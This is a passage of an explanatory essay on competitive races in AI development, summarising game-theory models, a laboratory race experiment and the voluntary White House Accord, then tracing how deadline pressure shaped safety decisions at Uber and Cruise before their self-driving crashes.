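A developer can often repair an AI product after launch, which weakens its incentive to test beforehand. If a firm whose launch fails can fix the product and win back half of the share it lost, failure costs it less, and even a firm with no rival tests for only 4.6 months instead of 8.8. With a rival and a 55/45 split, the first firm to launch doesn't test at all, because launching an untested product first is worth $275 billion, while going second after 4.6 months of testing is worth $274 billion.

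Launching a chatbot early may do little harm if the problem is that it gives clumsy answers. But a patch can't undo the damage if someone has already used a model to build a weapon, and developers can't patch copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

Structural biologists can't correct their work as easily as software developers can. Other teams eventually closed about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attributed to racing, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually meant starting again with a new crystal. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work, at $120,000 per structure, has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct a known fault for every user at once, but finding the fault can be harder, particularly if the model misbehaves only in rare situations.

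Developers can also release a model in stages, first to a few chosen customers and then to everyone. If the first stage impresses investors and wins early customers, the developer gets some of the reward for being first while still testing. But this works less well if a rival responds by immediately releasing its own model to the public. A small trial may also miss dangers that appear only among millions of users.

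Most of these models also give each firm a single launch that it can't take back, but AI developers release new models several times a year. A developer that comes second in the spring can try again in the summer, so each launch should carry a smaller prize than the whole market. Customers who remember a bad release can also punish the developer at the next one. A developer that must raise money before summer has less reason to wait for another chance. If investors believe the next model will settle which company wins, that launch looks much more like the single launch in the example.

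## Races in which a disaster would hit every competitor

In the launch-timing example, a firm whose launch failed lost its market share, and its rival could gain from the failure. A severe enough AI disaster, however, would ruin careful developers along with the careless one that caused it. That gives every developer a reason to avoid a disaster, but one developer's caution does little good if the others keep racing. Whether the shared danger slows a race depends largely on whether developers can see and respond to each other's moves.

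### Trading safety for speed

The formal argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80 percent chance of succeeding and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, which would leave every team with a payoff of zero.

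A team's "enmity" is how much it minds losing, on a scale from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it finds losing as bad as a disaster. A company can have high enmity for purely commercial reasons, without any hostility toward its rivals. If the winner takes the whole market, the loser earns nothing, just as it would after a disaster, so its enmity is 1. If the market splits 70/30, the loser earns 43 percent as much as the winner, so its enmity is 0.57.

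When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses:

safety = m ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

If the result is above 1, the team takes full precautions. Here, m is the gap between the weakest and strongest possible team. When m = 1, dropping every precaution raises a team's score by as much as that gap. The table applies the formula to two companies with m = 1, using the market splits from the launch-timing example.

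| Split between winner and loser | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 0.18 | 1 | 0% |
| 70/30 | 0.57 | 0.875 | 12.5% |
| 90/10 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 44% |
| Winner takes all | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

The companies take full precautions until the winner's share exceeds two-thirds, and then the danger rises quickly. With five companies and a winner-take-all market, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. But if skill counts for twice as much relative to haste (m = 2), two companies take full precautions even when the winner takes everything. Nobody has measured m for AI, so we can't use the model to estimate how large the danger is.

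Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In the winner-take-all case, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if both companies know each other's capability, because a leader with a close rival has to take more risk to stay ahead. Hopenhayn and Squintani similarly found that secrecy slows a preemption race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why the prospect of a bigger disaster might not make companies slow down. Suppose deploying a system carries the same risk whichever company does it, and a disaster would cost each company $500 billion. A company faces the same risk of that loss whether it goes first or lets its rival go first, so only the advantage of going first affects its choice. The same is true if the loss is $5 trillion. This assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. If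 one company's waiting led the other to wait too, the risk would no longer be the same for both choices.

### When restraint can last

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other by speeding up, slowing down or pausing AI development at any time. In the model, a safety threshold marks how capable AI can become before safety research and institutions fall behind. The threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm can increase its AI's capability at full speed.

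There is no danger while the most capable model is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, both firms face a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. The hazard rate stays the same or rises as the model gets further above the threshold. Pausing doesn't end the danger at once, because the existing model remains above the threshold until safety catches up.

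Suppose full-speed development makes a firm's profits grow by 40 percent a year, but a rival developing at full speed takes away 30 points of that growth. The threshold rises at half of full speed, and the hazard rate is the same anywhere above it. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both keep pace with the threshold, profits grow by 5 percent with no danger. What happens depends on the hazard rate:

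- Below 5 percent a year, the extra growth from racing is worth the risk to both firms. No promise to pace can last, because either firm would do better by racing.
- Between 5 and 20 percent, both firms would be better off pacing, and they can keep it up if each expects the other to do the same. But if each expects the other to race, both race. A firm that slowed down alone would give up its lead for only a brief period of safety.
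- Above 20 percent, permanent racing is no longer stable. A firm in the lead does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never will. Slowing to half speed costs it 20 points of growth, which is less than the danger it avoids until the rival catches up.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Even when the risk is high, a leader that is already far beyond the threshold may keep racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

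Raising both effects of development represents a market that rewards the leader more. Suppose a firm's own progress adds 80 points of growth and its rival's takes away 70. If both race, each still grows 10 percent, so pacing can still last only at hazard rates of at least 5 percent. But racing now breaks down only above a hazard rate of 40 percent, up from 20 percent. In this example, a stronger contest lets a race continue at risks that would otherwise have ended it, though restraint remains possible.

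Hidden progress makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that keep new models secret until deployment, so a firm that breaks a promise to pace can build a lead before its rival finds out. With a hazard rate of 6 percent a year and a discount rate of 15 percent, firms in the first market can sustain pacing if models stay hidden for no more than about eight months. In the market with the stronger contest, the limit is just over three months. If the danger is great enough, firms can sustain pacing no matter how long models stay hidden. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the period of secrecy by revealing progress before deployment.

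This differs from the finding that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only push them to hurry. When firms can respond to each other, the same knowledge lets them catch a rival that breaks its promise, which makes the promise more believable. AI developers can change their plans between releases, so the model in which firms can respond is probably closer to their situation.

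Investors could undermine this restraint by making firms impatient. If the hazard rate rises as firms get further ahead of safety, a firm that puts more weight on the near future, such as a developer that must raise money within the year, has less reason to pace. Restraint also depends on both firms recognising the danger. If one believes the hazard rate is 2 percent when it is really 10 percent, its rival can't count on it to hold back. The model omits such disagreements and includes only two firms. It also assumes that firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Firms that also cared about the public would find pacing easier.

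### How much of the haste is commercial?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to calculate how much of a dangerous race comes from competition for a commercial prize. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs divide their computing power among research that makes AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. More capability research shortens the takeoff period but leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe.

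When the labs race, each puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research. The takeoff period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits every lab's share to 0.06 percent, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent. The rule maximises the labs' combined profits, so even owners who cared only about money would gain from it.

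Two forces make the labs race faster than the rule would allow. One is the contest, since a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize. The other is an externality. A lab counts the harm that its speed does to its own prospects, but not the harm to the other two. Gan removes each force separately:

| Forces at work | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
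| Both | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33 percent, and then removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for the same improvement in its chance of winning.

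The result also depends on how dangerous the race is. The 75 percent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe:

| Share of the risk gap due to the contest | If racing carries a 75% risk | If racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
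| Average | 65% | 44% |

These percentages are based on Gan's assumption that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research. He doesn't observe how strongly the prize depends on speed, but works out how strong that dependence would have to be to make labs do so. The percentages therefore don't estimate how much competition influences real companies, let alone how much investors do.

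At that speed, another month of delay would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 to about 27 percent. For a lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates, that is equivalent to raising the company's value by roughly 2.8 percent. Waiting a month costs about 0.25 percent in interest, so the lab ought to wait. Since it doesn't, something else must make waiting cost about another 2.5 percent a month, and Gan attributes all of that to the contest. If a real lab moved that fast because its founder loved winning, or because its managers feared China or thought the danger exaggerated, Gan would still attribute its speed to the commercial prize under the same calculation.

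The answer could depend on how much danger managers see. If they put the chance of catastrophe at full speed below about 12 percent, impatience and the externality are enough in the model to make labs race at least as fast as assumed, even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, though the questions weren't specifically about a full-speed takeoff. Managers who share the typical researcher's view might therefore race even if there were no prize for being first.

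The model is more useful for seeing what happens when the prize changes. The fitted contest is far from winner-take-all, since a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins with a probability of 55 percent, against 33 percent when all three are level. If a head start matters half as much, capability research falls from 50 to 8 percent of computing power and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. If it matters twice as much, research rises to 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the risk rises to 81 percent. Investors who convinced a lab that the market was about to tip could have an effect like that of doubling the importance of a head start. But because the results change so much with this one assumption, the exact figures deserve little trust. Labs in the model also earn nothing from serving customers during the race, so they lose no revenue when they divert computing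 power from customers to research.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work.
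3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent board committee that oversees the results.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord is voluntary. It has no penalties and no limit on how fast companies may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

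In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. The accord can make the race somewhat safer if it leads labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The labs would respond to the lower danger by racing faster, raising capability research to 75 percent of computing power. The same amount of safety work under a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to about 4 percent.

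A promise by one lab to slow down wouldn't reduce the risk much in this model either. If one lab cut its capability research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the one the rule would bring if it bound all three labs.

Gan concludes that a voluntary promise about speed wouldn't last. This follows partly from the assumption that each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period, so no lab can punish another for breaking its word. Fudenberg and Koh allow punishment, and in their model voluntary restraint can last when the danger is serious enough and rivals can see it. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months means an average hazard rate of about 92 percent a year, far above the level at which racing gave way to restraint in either of the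 invented markets. Profits might grow much faster during a real takeoff than in those examples, which would make racing more attractive. Still, Gan's result is weaker evidence against voluntary agreements than it first appears.

The accord's outside audits could also help by showing each company what its rivals are developing. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so a rival may learn nothing from them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation. Gan's objection would still apply to a law that contained only the four layers, because companies could still develop AI as fast as they liked.

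### More firms or fewer

Investors influence how many developers can afford to compete. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the industry's resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster.

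When enough firms are competing, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer in a disaster whether or not it took part, "so, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This could help explain why company leaders warn about AI while spending billions to build it. It also suggests that a company's decision to keep racing doesn't show that its managers think the danger is small.

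Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms are racing. When there are few, more money can make AGI safer because firms spend some of it on safety. Once there are enough firms that they expect AGI to harm them, more money makes it less safe. Generous investors could therefore make a race between two developers safer and a race among ten more dangerous. Leading by example also looks more promising in this model than in Gan's, since a firm that convincingly commits to going slower leads its rivals to slow down too.

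In an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In the model, each firm decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions improve its chance of winning, and the risk to everyone depends only on the least careful firm. The risk is greatest when two firms compete. With more firms, loosening restrictions slightly is less likely to change who wins, so each firm has less reason to do it.

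The models disagree partly because they make different assumptions about the effect of a new competitor. In Polborn's model, a new competitor adds danger only if it is more reckless than everyone else. In the later model, a new competitor divides the industry's resources further. Gan finds that the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. The models therefore disagree on whether the race would become safer if winner-take-most beliefs led investors to abandon all but two developers.

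Models of these races differ less on the effect of the prize. In Polborn's model, if winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding the disaster, going from two firms to five reduces the incentive to loosen restrictions by about a third, while making a technical advantage twice as decisive doubles that incentive. If the advantage is decisive enough, every firm loosens its restrictions as far as it can, however small the prize.

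Polborn also finds that all firms end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the firm that values winning most. A more cautious firm gains nothing by keeping tighter restrictions, because its rival's recklessness already exposes it to the danger. By that logic, investors who expect a winner-take-most market would need to influence only one developer for the others to follow.

### Playing the race in a laboratory

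Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simple version of the race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. A Safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Each choice also earned points:

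| | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The player in front at the end won 100 points, or 50 each for a tie. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback, which the loser did not risk, and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent for a player who had never chosen Safe.

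Participants chose Unsafe frequently in all three versions, even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent versions. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

The scoring may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. If both players choose Safe throughout a race of nine rounds, the average length, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one player chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent version, one Unsafe choice in nine carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points, compared with about 109 in the 10 percent version. Players therefore had a strong incentive to take one unsafe step in every version.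 Yet if both always chose Unsafe in the 90 percent version, they could expect only about 7 points each.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants, who had played in 172 pairs. The clearest was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so. The effect was about as large as a rise from a 50 to a 65 percent chance.

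The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, being one step behind raised the chance of an Unsafe choice by an amount roughly equivalent to a rise from 50 to 57 percent. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the effect disappeared and may have reversed. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons in advance, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

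Players who fell behind and expected to lose also had more reason to choose Unsafe, because it earned more points each round and losers faced no setback. A struggling startup is in a similar position if its owners have little left to lose. But a trailing AI developer wouldn't escape a disaster that hit the whole industry, so it might be more careful than these players were.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race, and extended it to as many as five players. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often sometimes responded quite differently to their opponents and to their position in the race. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. In tests of whether the models understood the game, some repeated the rules correctly but lost track of the score or miscalculated expected payoffs. Describing the same game in different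 words could also change the models' choices. These results are therefore weak evidence of how people or companies behave in a race.

Rivalry alone can make people take risks, even in a game played for points. The participants had no investors, funding deadlines or foreign government to fear, yet they often chose the unsafe option and copied opponents who did. So if two AI companies shorten their testing one after the other, that isn't evidence of pressure from investors. A game with small stakes can't show how much risk a company would take when hundreds of billions of dollars and other people's lives depend on it. Unlike the players, companies also have lawyers, boards and safety teams who can object.

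The experiment couldn't test the effect of a winner-take-most prize, because the prize was the same in every version. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments in which people often took more risks when contests were closer to winner-take-all. A more direct test would have some pairs play for a 55/45 split and others for 90/10. Another could have some participants act as investors, paying players in instalments and deciding after each round whether to continue. If players with investors chose Unsafe more often than players without them, for the same prize and against the same opponents, the difference could be attributed to the investors.

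## What self-driving companies told investors and what they did

Companies were competing to develop self-driving cars and running them on public streets years before ChatGPT appeared. Technology firms and carmakers spent billions because they believed the market could one day be worth trillions, according to Autofile, which carried New York Times reporting. They announced dates for their first driverless services, and after two serious crashes, investigators and reporters learned much about how the companies had made decisions. Managers in at least one company reportedly weakened safety reviews to beat a rival. There is much less evidence that investors asked for anything like this.

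| Company | Main sources of money | Early target for a driverless service | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Venture investors, then the stock market from 2019 | End of 2018 | Never launched; sold the unit in 2020 |
| Cruise | General Motors, SoftBank, Honda and others | 2019 | Opened to the public in early 2022; closed after a 2023 crash |
| Waymo | Google's parent Alphabet, with outside investors from 2020 | 2018 | Opened to the public in October 2020 |
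| Tesla | Car sales and the stock market | 2020 | Started in June 2025 with an employee in each car |
| Aurora (trucks) | Stock market since 2021 | Late 2023 | Started in spring 2025 |

All five companies missed their launch targets, but promising investors a date could still have affected how they behaved while trying to meet it.

### Uber's prospectus and the Tempe crash

In April 2019, Uber filed the prospectus for its stock market listing. Among the risk factors, it warned that its business could suffer if it failed to develop self-driving technology "before our competitors". It also warned that the technology might not work as expected, or that people might think it less safe than a rival's.

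This is weak evidence of why Uber hurried. The company filed the document more than a year after one of its test cars had killed a pedestrian, so it can't show what managers were thinking before the crash. Lawyers also write risk factors partly to protect the company, since shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger they were warned about. The passage does show that Uber thought losing the race was worth disclosing. A comment from 2016 is better evidence of motive because it came before the crash. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, called self-driving cars "existential" for the company, since a rival without drivers to pay could undercut it.

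The crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit her. The car was driving itself, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

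1. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time it switched, it ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path.
2. With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised that a collision was imminent. Avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber's design allowed, and in that situation the software was set to hold back its response for one second.
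3. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alarm and began a gentle slowdown. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.
4. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

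Uber switched off Volvo's system because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to resolve conflicting commands. The NTSB criticised Uber for removing Volvo's protection without fully replacing it. After the crash, Uber found a way to keep Volvo's system available while its own software was driving.

That left the operator as the last safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for failing to guard against "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber could have used recordings from the cameras in its cars to check whether operators were paying attention, but it rarely looked at them. The unit had no safety division, and the NTSB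 found that it lacked staff with a background in safety management.

Uber had also made the operator's job harder. Fortune (2018), citing the New York Times, reported that Uber cut its staffing from two employees per car to one in October 2017, despite some staff members' safety concerns. The change let Uber drive more miles without hiring twice as many people, according to Business Insider. The remaining employee had to watch the road and record problems on a tablet.

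Removing the second operator fits the definition of cutting a safety corner better than anything else Uber did, because Uber dropped an existing precaution to collect more miles, even though employees objected. Not having a safety division fits only if Uber would have set one up without the pressure.

### Where Uber's pressure came from

Reporting from the time is fairly consistent about Uber's internal deadlines. The self-driving unit wanted permission to start testing a taxi service in Arizona before the end of 2018, according to internal documents described by ABC15, and it was pushing its cars to cover more miles. Jalopnik's *Uber Wanted To Put You In A Driverless Car* cited a New Yorker interview in which Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick in 2017, said Uber believed it could offer a driverless service by the end of 2018.

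The unit was far behind Google. Autofile reported that in March 2018 the unit was struggling to meet a target of 20 kilometres (about 13 miles) between human interventions. Google's cars went 5,600 miles between interventions, according to Boing Boing (2018). Companies test on different roads and count interventions differently, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

When Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive, he considered closing its self-driving unit, but he came to think it was important to the company's future. The unit's leaders planned to take him for a ride in April 2018 and wanted it to go smoothly. Seven current and former employees told Business Insider that the leaders feared he would cancel the project and they would lose their jobs. Directors were earning around $1 million a year, and some employees received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. One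 former engineer blamed the bonuses for all the bad behavior. Uber said only a few people had received them.

The decision to limit emergency braking has a more complicated history. In November 2017, a product manager circulated a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a large demonstration at the end of 2018. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve suddenly. They said this was for safety, because a car that brakes hard for an imaginary obstacle can cause a crash. One employee told Business Insider that the change might also make the ride smoother.

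The engineers' explanation is plausible. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit Uber's car from behind. The agency didn't say how many of these followed sudden braking. But if the engineers were right about the danger, the sensible response was to add protection elsewhere, whereas Uber had just gone from two operators per car to one.

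Employees had warned managers that the program was unsafe. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) described a leaked email in which employee Robbie Miller told top management about frequent accidents. Shortly before the crash, a senior safety driver also sent the head of the unit a long list of complaints.

None of these accounts describes an investor asking for a launch or for less testing. They trace the pressure to a new chief executive, managers who feared for their jobs and a bonus scheme. Investors may still have had an indirect influence. Khosrowshahi was preparing Uber for a listing in 2019 while the unit was spending about $600 million a year, so he had good reason to question the expense. According to Jalopnik, the unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, described the challenge as making a self-driving car quickly and cheaply enough to solve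 Uber's revenue problems. But an investor who wanted Uber to lose less money might have preferred to close the unit, which would have kept its cars off the road.

The threat of closure worked much like staged financing, since the unit had to impress the person who controlled its next budget. This pressure doesn't depend on outside investors, so even a research team at a very rich company could face it.

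The unit still faced deadlines after Herzberg's death. In September 2018, its leaders were told they needed "to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019", according to documents seen by Business Insider. The timing fits the planned listing, but the quoted documents don't mention the listing.

### SoftBank's payment to Cruise

Part of the funding for Cruise, the self-driving company controlled by General Motors (GM), depended on a milestone. In May 2018, the SoftBank Vision Fund, a very large technology fund, agreed to invest $2.25 billion, with $900 million paid at once and $1.35 billion when Cruise's cars were "ready for commercial deployment", as Fortune (2018) reported. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan's Softbank investing $2.25 billion in GM's driverless car business* (2018) gave 2019 as the planned launch date. The deal valued Cruise at $11.5 billion.

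Because 60 percent of the money depended on a launch, Cruise seemed to have a direct incentive to hurry. Yet in July 2019 it postponed the service, saying it needed more testing, and it didn't begin offering the public driverless rides until early 2022. The incentive may have been weak because Cruise could raise money elsewhere. *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) lists Microsoft, Honda and the fund manager T. Rowe Price among Cruise's other large investors.

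The milestone was also open to interpretation. When Cruise reached it, co-founder Kyle Vogt said SoftBank had agreed to pay once the company "started operating fully driverless cars", according to Robotics 24/7's *Cruise to Get $1.35B More From SoftBank to Commercialize Autonomous Vehicles*. Cruise didn't start charging passengers until June 2022. A milestone that counts free rides is easier to reach early than one that requires a working business. The payment may therefore have influenced the timing of the 2022 opening, though no reporting shows that Cruise skipped tests to qualify for it.

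Cruise expanded fastest after SoftBank, its most demanding outside investor, had left, so SoftBank's money can't explain what Cruise did in that period. GM bought SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion in March 2022 and invested another $1.35 billion in Cruise to replace the payment SoftBank had promised (GM, 2022). Cruise then dropped the idea of a stock market listing and created a scheme that let employees sell shares without one (Hetzner, 2022, *GM shuts the door on a Cruise IPO*).

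### GM's revenue targets

GM's shareholders still followed Cruise. Fortune (2023) described Cruise as GM's chance to be seen, and valued, as a technology company, and said Vogt was a constant presence on calls with investors. GM had told investors that Cruise could earn $50 billion a year by 2030. Executives had called driverless ride-hailing an $8 trillion opportunity that GM would lead, according to NBC Washington.

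Vogt, by then chief executive, gave investors shorter-term targets. In September 2022, he told a Goldman Sachs conference that Cruise would open in Phoenix and Austin within 90 days and aimed for $1 billion in revenue by 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2022). Cruise was then running up to 70 driverless cars. The following year, GM's finance chief, Paul Jacobson, repeated the $1 billion target at a JP Morgan conference. According to EV inFocus' *No lithium market rebound this year*, he said it was "time to start putting up the numbers".

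Those numbers required enormous growth. If each car earned $200 a day, Cruise would have needed about 13,700 cars running every day to bring in $1 billion a year. Its San Francisco fleet peaked at about 400. A target like that makes every postponed city or smaller fleet look like a failure, even if nobody asks for weaker safety checks.

Yet Cruise's internal checks reportedly got weaker. *Barra confronts a litany of GM hurdles* (2023), a Bloomberg article published in The Star, described the "Launch Readiness Reviews" that Cruise held before adding cars, hours or territory. About a dozen measures all had to be "green". People familiar with the reviews said Vogt began bending the rules. For example, Cruise's cars sometimes drove through caution tape around construction sites, and he decided this was tolerable if it was rare.

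According to the article, Vogt told executives that Cruise had to win customers in each city before Waymo did, much as Uber had raced Lyft. Anonymous sources said he softened the reviews to meet this goal. If they were right, he weakened an existing precaution because he thought the first company into each city would keep its customers, which is close to a winner-take-most argument. Neither Vogt nor Cruise commented.

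Investors' role is harder to establish, because Vogt's desire to beat Waymo and GM's revenue targets were both reasons to expand quickly, and no published document shows which mattered more to him. GM also sometimes pressed for caution. Welch reported that GM executives, including its general counsel, questioned whether Cruise's processes were robust enough, and that Cruise employees debated running fewer cars in parts of San Francisco. Vogt dismissed the concerns. GM also refused to build more than a few test models of Cruise's new shuttle, which had no steering wheel, until federal regulators approved it.

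GM's annual report for 2022 said Cruise aimed to deliver its services "as soon as possible" but called safety the "gating metric", meaning that the timing of Cruise's expansion would depend on safety. Investors who read the report could not have known that Cruise's chief executive was reportedly loosening the measures used to decide when to expand.

### The dragging and its aftermath

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the accident as a side-on collision, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and severely injuring her.

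It is unclear whether haste contributed to this crash. Engineers hired to analyse it found that the robotaxi had tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, but its software hadn't accounted for a possible collision between them. Within a month, Cruise had written an update that would have kept the car still after the impact. Cruise could therefore fix the fault quickly once it understood it, but this doesn't show that the company had known about the fault when it launched. The crash was also the first in which a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian, after more than five million miles of driving. Nothing connects the fault to the reviews that Vogt had reportedly softened.

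The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise told officials about the accident, and Cruise (2024) filed the report with California regulators. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but they were not asked to assess the safety of Cruise's cars or its safety processes.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators the next day. Employees at the briefings planned to show a video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision, and one executive wrote that they were "under siege". The leaders wanted to expand in San Francisco at the time.

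Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM had hired, concluded that the evidence didn't show an intention to mislead regulators. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 and submit to three years of conditions in exchange for a deferred prosecution.

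The federal road safety regulator imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, according to Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*. Cruise had lost $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, or about $7 million a day, so the two penalties together equaled about seven hours of losses.

Losing permission to operate was far more expensive. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, hours after GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had told analysts that Cruise had a "tremendous opportunity to grow". Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles. Vogt resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and an increasingly competitive market (GM, 2024). GM had spent more than $10 billion on the business. An owner that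 cared only about profit would still have wanted more caution if it had foreseen this.

### Waymo's slower start

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and could draw on Alphabet's advertising profits. In 2013, Google was testing a system that drove on highways while a person supervised. Employees trying it out stopped paying attention, and at least one fell asleep. Google dropped the product and decided to work only on cars that needed no supervision. The operator in Tempe became distracted in much the same way five years later. Google could afford to drop a product that a startup with eight months of cash might have had to release.

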